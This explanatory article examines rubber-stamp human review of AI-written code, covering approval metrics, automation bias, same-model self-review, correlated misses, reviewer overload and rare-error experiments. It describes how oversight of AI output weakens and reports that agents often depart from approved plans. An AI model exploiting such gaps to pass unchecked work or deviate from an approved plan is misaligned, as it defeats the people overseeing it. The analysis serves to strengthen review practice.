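# Rubber-Stamp Human Review in AI Pipelines, and Reviewers Who Use the Same Model to Check Its Work

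## What human review is for, and how it becomes a rubber stamp

Human review of AI work means that a person examines an AI system's output, with the power to reject it, before it takes effect. Organisations use it when AI writes code, suggests prescriptions, assesses insurance claims or drafts court filings, and some laws require it. The reviewer's job is to catch mistakes and answer for the result. People call a review a rubber stamp when the reviewer approves the work without examining it.

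The worry has grown because AI now does work in several steps with few people in between. A pipeline is a sequence of steps in which each step's output, made by a model or a person, is the next step's input. A handoff is the point where work passes from one step or reviewer to the next. At some handoffs a person looks at the work, and at others a program passes it on without human review.

### From a request to a merged change

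Software teams have described their pipelines in the most detail. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development lifecycle (SDLC) from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the example of an insurer. Customers phone to ask where their claim is, and someone in claims operations wants the customer website to show the status of each claim.

That person talks the idea through with Claude, which writes it up as a short request. Claude turns the request into a specification, and the specification into a plan that names the files to change and the tests that will show the change works. Once an engineer accepts the plan, Claude can write the code and tests without asking before each edit, run the tests and correct its own mistakes. The result is a pull request, a proposed change to a code base that colleagues review before they merge it. Claude also reviews the pull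 request for bugs, security problems and departures from the specification and plan. Finally, the code owner, who is responsible for that part of the code, approves the merge.

GitHub documents a similar sequence for its Copilot coding agent. The agent also writes the pull request description, so the approver starts from the model's own summary of its work.

| Handoff | Who checks | What that person sees | What can stay out of sight |
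|---|---|---|---|
| Request to specification | Product owner | The model's write-up of the idea | Needs that nobody mentioned |
| Specification to plan | Product owner | The specification and the concerns the model flagged | Concerns it did not flag |
| Plan to code | Engineer | Files, order of work, risks, proposed tests | The code, which does not exist yet |
| Code to pull request | Often nobody; the model runs the tests | Nothing, or a log | Everything the tests do not cover |
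| Pull request to merge | Code owner | Changed lines, summary, test results, the model's findings | Whatever the owner does not read |

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* shows what the model's findings might look like for the insurer's change. Two are labeled "Important". The first is that the new panel fetches data every time it redraws, although the plan required it to store results because the older system behind it accepts only 50 requests a second. The second is that an error message copies the policyholder's name into a log. A third, minor finding is a missing test. Catching the first problem depends on comparing the code with the plan, which a reviewer looking only at the changed lines would not have open, so the model's review is useful. But the code owner can't tell from the list whether there is a fourth problem. Teams can also have Claude fix the findings before the owner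 looks, so that the owner sees a pull request with every test passing and every comment resolved.

Rules about who may approve a change are sensible, but they guarantee only that another person approves it, not that anyone has read the code. Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approving review towards the required number, and advises teams to require approval from human code owners. GitHub doesn't let its agent approve or merge changes, and doesn't let the person who requested a change approve it.

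An approval also covers only what the reviewer saw. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) focused their supervision on the plan, hoping to have less to supervise later. But agents often depart from their plans, according to an analysis of 16,991 agent runs cited in *Waypoint* (2026), so approving the plan does not amount to approving the code. The version delivered can also differ from the version checked. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins describes a Florida case in which an uncorrected AI-generated draft reached an appeal court, even though the lawyer told the court he had found the invented authorities and removed them.

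### The test for a rubber stamp

Rubber-stamp review is approval that the reviewer would have given even if the work had contained a serious error. Testing for it means asking whether the reviewer would have withheld approval if the work had been wrong, which it usually was not.

On this definition, someone can rubber-stamp good work. A quick approval can be genuine if the reviewer knows the code well and would have stopped at a mistake. A review can also be genuine for one type of error and a rubber stamp for another, since a reviewer who would notice a crash may never notice a name in a log. The measures that matter are the catch rate, which is the share of the errors present that a reviewer finds, and its complement, the miss rate.

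Approval counts reveal very little about either. Suppose a share *p* of changes contains a serious error, the reviewer misses a share *m* of those, and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the sound ones. Then

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *pm*

If 2% of changes are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 98% and a reviewer who approves everything approves 100%. A third reviewer, who rejects 2% of the sound changes over matters of taste and approves every change with a serious error, approves 98.04%. On a dashboard, the third reviewer looks just like the perfect one. Both careless review and good work can produce a high approval rate.

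The override rate, the share of a machine's outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, is also an unreliable measure of oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends tracking it but cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. GitHub gives administrators counts of merged pull requests and the median time to merge, which are useful for tracking throughput but provide almost no evidence of how carefully reviewers checked the code.

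Reviewers can put in extra effort and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not expose, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond the compulsory step, but much of it could not have found the problem. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that, but trying a charge with an equal refund would. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

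Participants spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the defect. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), so a manager who judged diligence by keystrokes would have been misled. The tasks were short and the catch rate ranged from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall rate does not predict how many defects working teams would catch.

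Someone who approves two thousand unfamiliar lines within a minute has not read them properly, but a long review is much weaker evidence of careful reading. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates hold steady, and for disagreement that fades over a session. They add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever gets measured. The more direct method is the seeded error, a known mistake deliberately put into the work to see whether the reviewer catches it.

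### Three causes

One cause of rubber-stamping is too little time per item. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. Ten changes a day at thirty minutes each take five hours. Thirty take fifteen hours, so the reviewer must leave some unread or read them all badly. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company rose 200% in a year, the same tripling as in this example, and acknowledges that many pull requests get skimmed. One practitioner cited in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000.

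Naito's inequality is a hypothesis without measured values, but he points to evidence from patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours examiners get for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are less often valid. No AI is involved there, so lack of time alone is enough to weaken review.

Another cause is reliance on other checkers. In *Four reviews before I see the code* (2026), a developer describes having his agents' changes checked against the specification, then reviewed locally, then reviewed by a cloud service, before he looks at them himself. This may work very well, but he sees only code that has passed every other check, which gives any reviewer good reason to expect it to be fine. If the earlier checkers also rely on the person at the end, an error can get past everyone even though each behaves reasonably. Developers can rely on tests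 in the same way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, and found that many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

The remaining cause is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software, quotes the definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it.

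In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients, each with one dangerous item on the list of drugs. Without software, students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of cases. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one, they missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of cases. They also withheld the safe drug in 64.3% of cases, compared with 7.4% without software. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and could consult a drug reference.

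The silence and the false alarm came together, so some students may have dealt with the alarm and considered the job done. The omission figure may therefore not be due to silence alone. Still, an earlier study, *Automation*, compared people's performance on identical events with and without a decision aid and traced omission errors to the presence of the aid, not to general complacency. The aid modestly improved performance on the other events, where it worked correctly.

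In practice, these causes overlap. A hurried reviewer has more reason to trust a passing test or a clean report. The distinction still matters because extra time fixes only the shortage of time, and a reviewer with a free afternoon may still check only what the model listed.

### When the checker is the same model

In the insurer's pipeline, Claude both writes and reviews the code. Same-model review means using a model to check its own output, either directly or through a person who relies on the model's summary, critique or verdict. Its three forms leave the person with very different amounts to do.

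The model may do the reviewing while a person signs. The signature adds authority and someone to hold responsible, but no new information about the code. Or the person may read the model's summary instead of the work. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described glancing over an agent's closing summary to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This can reveal a bad intention or a misunderstanding, but not an error that the summary omits. Finally, the person may read the work and ask the model about it. How much this helps depends heavily on the question. Another interviewee has the agent draw a diagram of how data flows through a large change, then looks for missing parts himself. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study who ask the agent to "check the code" can end up with a record of verification but no independent judgement about where the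 code might fail.

Human review and same-model review share the problem of error correlation, in which two checkers miss the same items more often than their separate miss rates would predict. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that independence is a property of a pair of checkers, not of either one alone. In his account, a model is likely to overlook the flaws it is inclined to write because the same training shaped both habits. He presents the claim that building, defending and testing fail together as a hypothesis that has not yet been directly measured. A human reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming a view also loses some of the independence that made the human check worth having.

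Anthropic's guide suggests running the final check in a fresh session so that the assumptions behind the code do not influence the verdict. This is only a partial answer, because a fresh session discards the earlier conversation but still uses the same trained model.

### The two jobs of review

Review should find errors, but it should also help people keep understanding the system. A pipeline can catch errors well even as people lose that understanding. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that he reads and approves every line because his coworkers make decisions in meetings that depend on his knowing exactly how the code works. Another spent a surprising amount of time on a change as small as a font size, in agent-written code that he had never properly understood.

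*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the code without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that overseeing automated work erodes the skills needed to do it. Their position paper draws on decades of automation research, but there is still little long-run evidence on AI agents.

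A third interviewee argued that people don't need to understand the code, and can let AI regenerate it at will, if they take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the designers want. Such complete tests are hard to write. In the billing task above, the refunds were wrong even though the supplied tests passed.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use mathematical theory to calculate how useful several checks are if they share errors or run short of time, but someone still has to measure whether that happens. Experiments on people come closest to the test for a rubber stamp, because the experimenters plant the errors and can count how many get through. However, participants usually work on short, low-stakes tasks and often see far more errors than a reviewer normally would. Tests of models can cover thousands of items and show how often a model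 misses its own mistakes, but they don't include the person who reads its verdict.

Records and surveys of software teams cover real code written under real deadlines, but they do not list the errors that nobody noticed. AI developers' accounts of their own practice describe things outsiders cannot observe, but they come from companies with tools to sell. Court rulings and incident reports can establish exactly how an error passed every check and took effect. They cannot show how often checks fail, because successful checks seldom leave a court record. Trials of changes to the review process can show whether those changes help, provided they measure how many errors reviewers catch, not just how fast or satisfied the reviewers are.

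## Theory: what several checks are worth when they share errors or time

Two reviewers who each miss 40% of errors will together miss only 16% if their misses are independent. This section uses probability theory to work out what happens when the misses are not independent, or when the reviewers run short of time. Unless a named study supplied the numbers, the worked examples use assumed miss rates, times and volumes, so the comparisons matter more than any single result.

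### Two checks and the correlation between them

Suppose a week's AI-written changes contain *N* serious errors, and two reviewers each look at every change. Either can stop an error, so it escapes only if both miss it. The first reviewer misses a share *m*₁, which leaves *N* × *m*₁ errors. If the second is as likely to miss these as any others, then

escaped errors = *N* × *m*₁ × *m*₂

and every further independent check multiplies the result by its own miss rate. Of 100 errors, 40 get past the first reviewer and 16 get past both.

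The doubtful step is "as likely to miss these as any others". The errors that remain are the ones the first reviewer couldn't see, and they may be hard for the second reviewer too. To measure this, score each reviewer 1 for a missed error and 0 for a caught one. If both have the same miss rate *m*, the correlation *r* between their scores is the share of errors both miss, minus *m*², divided by *m*(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives

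share both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If each reviewer misses 40% of errors (*m* = 0.4), both miss the same error 16% of the time at *r* = 0, 22% at *r* = 0.25 and 40% at *r* = 1. Dividing these figures by *m* gives the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses, which is 40%, 55% and 100%. At *r* = 1, the second review therefore adds nothing. Auditing each reviewer separately would show a 60% catch rate in all three cases, so the overlap can only be found by comparing their misses error by error.

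### Why checkers who never met miss the same errors

Reviewers can miss the same errors without copying each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, assuming only that some inputs are harder than others. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the results. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, found that similar results hold when several fault-finding techniques examine a single program, which is closer to review.

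For reviewers, the argument runs as follows. Let *θ* be the share of all the reviewers a company might have picked who would miss a particular error. If the company picks two of them at random, both miss that error with probability *θ*². Averaging over all the errors gives

share both miss = average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the answer under independence. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every error is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails in 26% of trials instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

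The gap grows quickly as difficulty varies more. If reviewers miss 10% of the easy half of the errors and 70% of the hard half, the average miss rate is still 40%, but two reviewers now both miss 25% of the errors. This gives *r* = 0.375, even though the reviewers don't communicate and share no training beyond whatever makes hard errors hard.

Programs with low failure rates don't necessarily fail independently, because independence depends on how much difficulty varies across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority vote needs to get below one failure in a billion when the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. It needs five if the programs fail independently, but seventeen under the distribution of difficulty they chose. They made up that distribution because nobody had the data, so the seventeen only illustrates how far off a calculation that assumes independence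 can be.

They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all of this. The table compares three sets of errors with the same average miss rate.

| How hard the errors are | One reviewer misses | Two miss | Three miss | Ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All missed by 40% of reviewers | 40% | 16% | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| Half missed by 10%, half by 70% | 40% | 25% | 17% | 1.4% |
| Four fifths missed by 25%, one fifth by everyone | 40% | 25% | 21% | 20% |

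The last two rows have the same values for one reviewer and for two, and the same correlation between reviewers. With ten reviewers, almost no errors from one set escape, but a fifth of the other set still does. A team that measured the correlation between two reviewers could not tell which set it had, so it would not know whether a third reviewer was worth hiring.

Real programs do fail together. In the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. After passing 200 test cases, each ran on a million more. Individually the programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than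 they would have if their failures were independent.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It tested 48 working programs from five agent systems, in three programming languages. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed on about 115 of the inputs. The actual number was 429. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle passing through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle containing them. Changing the language or the vendor did not reliably remove the mistake.

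Redundancy still helped. A majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of all the individual failures came from one very bad program, which two better programs could outvote. Trios tended to either make no errors or repeat the shared mistake, and those that failed at all did so on about 416 inputs on average, close to the worst case of 419. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) is broader, covering twelve models and 224 problems. By Ghanem's account, a vote of five programs gave less than half the improvement that independence would have allowed.

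The best reason to combine different kinds of checker is that the correlation between their misses can be negative. Suppose a person misses 10% of one half of the errors and 70% of the other half, and a tool has the opposite weakness. Each misses 40% overall, but together they miss only 7%, compared with 16% for independent checkers and 25% for two reviewers with the same weakness. A second checker with a worse overall score can therefore be a sensible choice if it is good at catching the errors the first tends to miss.

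### When the writer and the checker share a weakness

The same reasoning applies to a writer and a checker. Ghanem uses *b* for the chance that the writer makes an error on a particular task and *t* for the chance that the checker misses it, and derives

escape rate = average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive if the writer errs most often on the tasks where the checker misses the largest share of errors. Suppose that on half the tasks the writer errs 2% of the time and the checker misses 10% of errors, while on the other half the writer errs 18% of the time and the checker misses 70%. Multiplying the average rates, 10% and 40%, suggests that an error gets through on 4% of tasks. The true figure is 6.4%, because most of the errors occur in the half where the checker misses 70% of them.

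A checker can do well on planted errors and much worse on the errors the model really makes. If someone planted errors evenly across these tasks, the checker would miss 40% of them, but it misses 64% of the model's own errors. Ghanem proposes the ratio of the two rates, here 1.6, as a measure of how far a writer and a checker share their blind spots, with 1 meaning independence. The ratio for actual models has to be measured.

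### A person who works after a machine

Everything so far treats the checkers as separate, but a person who sees an AI reviewer's findings is no longer a separate checker. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out a formula for this situation. Their case was breast cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a person decides whether to recall the patient. They first considered treating the person and the software as parallel detectors, then dropped the idea because they couldn't be sure that the marks left the person's own reading unchanged. Their formula makes no assumption about that:

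overall miss rate = (person's miss rate where the machine succeeded × machine's catch rate) + (person's miss rate where the machine failed × machine's miss rate)

Suppose some code has 50 errors, the AI reviewer misses 20, and the team fixes all 30 that it flags. The first term is then zero, so the number of errors left depends only on how many of the other 20 the person misses. A person who independently misses 30% of them lets 6 through, while one who mainly reads the AI's findings and misses 90% of them lets 18 through.

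Without AI, a person who missed 30% of all 50 errors would have let 15 through. Adding the AI reviewer, which caught 30 errors, therefore made the outcome much better with the first person and worse with the second. The outcome would be the same with or without the AI if the person missed 75% of the remaining 20 errors. The AI catches 60% of the errors in every case, so a team can't work out from an AI reviewer's benchmark score how many errors will escape.

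A person's high miss rate on the cases the machine missed does not prove that the person relied on the machine. Strigini and colleagues point out that both may fail because the cases are hard, so the person would have done no better without the machine. Distinguishing reliance from difficulty requires giving comparable people the same cases with and without the machine's output.

Their numerical example also shows that improving the software helps more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. The numbers are invented, though they describe the orders of magnitude as realistic. In the example, nine in ten cancers are easy, and the reader misses 14% of those when the software marks them and 18% when it doesn't. For the difficult tenth, the reader misses 40% with a mark and 90% without. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers. Making the software ten times less likely to miss an easy cancer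 lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers find most easy cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even if the software marked every cancer, the reader would still miss 16.6%, because readers sometimes dismiss a correct mark.

These predictions assume that readers behave the same way after the software improves, and Strigini and colleagues warn that they may not. Suppose a new version of the AI reviewer misses only 10 of the 50 errors in the earlier example. If the person relaxes in response, and their miss rate on the remaining errors rises from 30% to 70%, 7 errors escape instead of 6. The formula can't predict how people will respond to a better machine, but it shows that the number to watch is the person's catch rate on errors the machine missed.

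### Thirty minutes or ten

A simple way to include time is to assume that a reviewer who has not yet found an error has the same chance of finding it in every minute of reading. If finding it takes 20 minutes on average, then after *t* minutes

catch rate = 1 − e^(−*t*/20)

Take a reviewer with 20 hours a week, divided equally among the changes, of which 5% contain one serious error each.

| Changes a week | Minutes each | Catch rate | Errors present | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
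|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 78% | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 80 | 15 | 53% | 4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 120 | 10 | 39% | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 240 | 5 | 22% | 12 | 2.7 | 9.3 |

Going from 40 to 120 changes triples the number of errors, even though the agent's code is no worse than before. The number of errors that escape review rises eightfold, because the reviewer also overlooks a larger share of them.

The number of errors caught also rises, by about half, so a manager who counted the problems found in review would conclude that it was working better than ever. In this model, the reviewer spends 5% of their time, or one hour a week, on faulty changes, and each find takes 20 minutes, so the count levels off at three a week however many changes arrive. Naito makes the related point in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. *Risks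 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents outpace the people reviewing them, and warns that this can happen long before anything visibly goes wrong.

The 20 minutes is an assumption, and so is the shape of the curve, which matters more. With this curve the first minutes are the most productive, so spending ten minutes on each of the 120 changes catches 2.4 errors, while spending half an hour on each of 40 and ignoring the rest catches 1.55. But if the reviewer needs ten minutes to understand a change before being able to find anything, the first approach catches nothing and the second catches about 1.3. Whether an overloaded reviewer should skim everything or read a sample therefore depends on how long unfamiliar code takes to understand, which can't be worked out from theory.

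### More handoffs

Three independent checks that each catch 70% of errors let through 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If each catches only 35%, they let through 27%, about ten times as many. One reviewer who catches 70% lets through 30%. So if each reviewer relaxes because two colleagues will also look, and catch rates halve as a result, the organisation pays for three reviews that together catch barely more errors than one reviewer at 70%.

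Adding reviewers doesn't make up for a shortage of time, either. Under the catch-rate curve above, three people who each spend ten minutes on a change let through 0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61, or 22% of the errors, the same share as one person who spends thirty minutes. Splitting the time catches more errors only if the three notice different things, and it catches fewer if each must first spend time working out what the change does. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of sound changes, three will reject almost 6%.

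An error in a pipeline with three checks may not go through all three, because it meets only the checks after the point where it enters. An error in the specification goes through every later check, while one introduced when the agent writes the code goes through fewer. If each check catches 70% of the errors that reach it, 2.7% of errors escape three checks, 9% escape two and 30% escape one. But reviewers who compare the code with the specification will approve code that faithfully implements a mistake in the specification, so a later check may have a catch rate of zero for that mistake.

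### When output keeps growing

So far we have assumed a fixed volume of work. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) argues that human review must become nominal if output keeps growing. His premises are that people remain liable for what AI produces, that a person can scrutinise only so much per hour, and that cheap generation and competition keep pushing output up. Once output passes that limit, reviewers are still responsible for work they can't fully check. He adds that repeated exposure to fluent AI text may shift a reviewer's sense of what is normal, making errors harder to notice even with full attention. In the time model, each error would then take longer to find. If the average rose from 20 minutes to 30, a ten-minute review would catch 28% of errors instead of 39%. Naito presents his argument as conditional, and the size of any such effect in reviewers of AI work is unknown.

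In *Flow-by-Flow* he needs less. Capacity may grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the load (the total reviewer time needed). If load grows by a fraction *g* a year and capacity starts at *s* times the load and stays there, load overtakes it after

years until overload = ln *s* / ln(1 + *g*)

If code output grows 30% a year, a team with twice the review capacity it needs will run short in 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers is a one-time gain of another 2.6 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% gives the original team about five years. If output kept tripling every year, as Anthropic says it did for its engineers over one year, doubling the reviewers would add less than eight months. Hiring a fixed number of reviewers each year delays the shortfall, but preventing it requires capacity to grow at the same compound rate as output.

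The mathematics is sound, but "nominal" is a strong word for the result. In the time model, the catch rate falls from 78% to 39% to 22% with no abrupt change at the limit, and a reviewer at 39% still stops some errors. Review would become a rubber stamp only if reviewers changed their behaviour, for example by approving changes in batches, and experiments are needed to show whether people do this under load.

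Naito also limits the argument to work where errors have very serious consequences, no mechanical test can establish correctness, a person or organisation is accountable, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and journals fit these conditions. Most software teams fit them poorly, because tests can check part of the work and the team decides how much code to ask for. A public open-source project that accepts changes from strangers fits better.

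Several measures can keep a team out of the trap, and the same 120 changes can be used to roughly estimate how much each would help. Automatic tests that stop half of the 6 errors before review would cut the escapes from 3.6 to 1.8, if the remaining errors were no harder for reviewers to catch. They probably would be harder, since tests remove the errors that are easy to test for. But Ghanem notes that a conventional analyser or a formal proof doesn't share a language model's tendencies, so for the types of error it covers, it provides the independence that a second model may lack.

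Sorting changes by risk can help as much. Suppose 30 of the 120 changes contain 5 of the 6 errors, and the reviewer spends 30 minutes on each of those and a little over 3 minutes on each of the other 90. About 2 errors escape. If the sorting is no better than chance, about 4.1 escape, which is more than if the reviewer spent equal time on every change. A team that has the model that wrote the code also rate its risk is relying on those ratings to identify the changes that contain the model's own mistakes.

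The benefit of smaller changes is less obvious. Cutting every change in two doubles the number of changes and halves the reading for each, so the total load stays the same. The gain is that reviewers have fewer interactions to check. A change with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that might conflict, while two changes with five parts each have 20 in total. The other 25 pairs run across the two changes, and nobody will check them unless a reviewer looks at both together, so splitting works well only when the halves really are separate.

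Using AI to check AI is the obvious remaining answer to a shortage of reviewers. Naito objects that someone must then verify the verifier. This objection is persuasive when nobody knows the AI reviewer's miss rate, but less so when a team has tested the reviewer on errors like those its agents make, because people can then inspect a sample of its verdicts instead of every change. The team would still have to decide what miss rate is acceptable and repeat the test when the model changes.

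Naito proposes limiting what enters review. A cap on reviewing hours protects the time spent on each item, but if more work arrives than reviewers finish, the queue grows without limit. A team that received 120 changes a week and reviewed 40 properly would have more than 4,000 waiting after a year. Long before that, it would have to request fewer changes from its agents or decide which changes can go ahead without a person reading them.

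## Experiments on human checkers: heavy loads, rare errors and shared responsibility

The calculations in the previous section mostly treated a reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but in experiments it varies. The same person, looking for the same kind of error, misses a larger share of them when they are rare and may try less hard when a colleague has already looked. Little of this research involves AI, and most of it comes from baggage screening, radiology and hospital wards, where people have double-checked each other's work for decades.

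### When errors are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that contain a target.

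Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found the same pattern and then eliminated most of it. Their 20 young adults looked for a tool among photographs of toys, birds, clothes and fruit, with no time limit. The experimenters warned them that tools would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically. Half of the participants could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

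| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, answers final | Tools missed, answers reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were therefore slips of the hand by people who noticed the tool just after answering. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explained missed tumours, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while these participants took under three seconds per picture.

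Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, so that only about 1% of all the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

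The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The researchers couldn't have raised the clinic's cancer rate to 50% without everyone noticing.

An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. Both results can be right, because when disease is rare a radiologist may rank cases by suspicion just as well but want stronger evidence before calling one abnormal. In Evans and colleagues' study, the false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, which fits this explanation, though the difference could be due to chance. When a reviewer has to approve or reject work, the amount of evidence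 they want before rejecting it determines what gets through.

People may miss rare errors largely because they get bored and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 online volunteers each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some volunteers and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, a prompt asked whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. Volunteers missed more when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, the target's rarity explained little more once mind wandering was taken into account. The differences between the statistical models were often small, so the researchers don't conclude that mind wandering explains everything. The measure also depends on people noticing and admitting that their minds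 had wandered.

One type of error can also be rare among many. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used data from a game in which players screen airport baggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A code reviewer who sees missing tests every day and a privacy leak once a year might have a similar gap, which would not be visible in their overall catch rate.

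### How one good check weakens the next

Every successful check makes errors rarer for the next reviewer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious error, and reviewers miss errors at the rates Fleck and Mitroff measured when answers were final. At this 10% prevalence, the first reviewer misses 19 errors. The team fixes the other 81, which lowers the prevalence to about 2%. The second reviewer then misses 31% of the remaining 19 and lets about 6 through. If the second reviewer had the same miss rate as the first, fewer than 4 would have gotten through.

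Nobody in this example is lazy or less skilled, and the two reviewers don't share any blind spots. A third reviewer who read ten changes a day would encounter an error about once every three working weeks. Naito expects more accurate AI models to have a similar effect, with reviewers checking less as errors become rarer.

The earlier check is still worth having, since the number of errors falls from 100 to 19 to 6, but the later checks contribute less than their catch rates on common errors would suggest. A test set in which half the items are faulty will overstate how well a reviewer performs at the end of a pipeline.

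The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried making to the task, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that increased detection of rare targets was adding bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer. It also produced more false alarms.

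### Speed and workload

*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that people make more mistakes when they answer too quickly or are tired. Performance also drops when someone works on a task for a long time. A reviewer with a long queue could therefore get worse late in the day, even with the same time for each item.

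Slowing people down may not stop them from missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered about a quarter of a second faster on the pictures leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a find. But when Wolfe's group penalised fast answers, people slowed down and still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that some may have waited before starting to search, or that keeping track of time became a second task. A minimum review time for pull requests could fail in the same way.

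Widely promoted figures on code review come from a study by SmartBear, which sells a code review tool. Over ten months, 50 developers at Cisco used the tool for 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code, SmartBear's founder told Dr. Dobb's. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at once.

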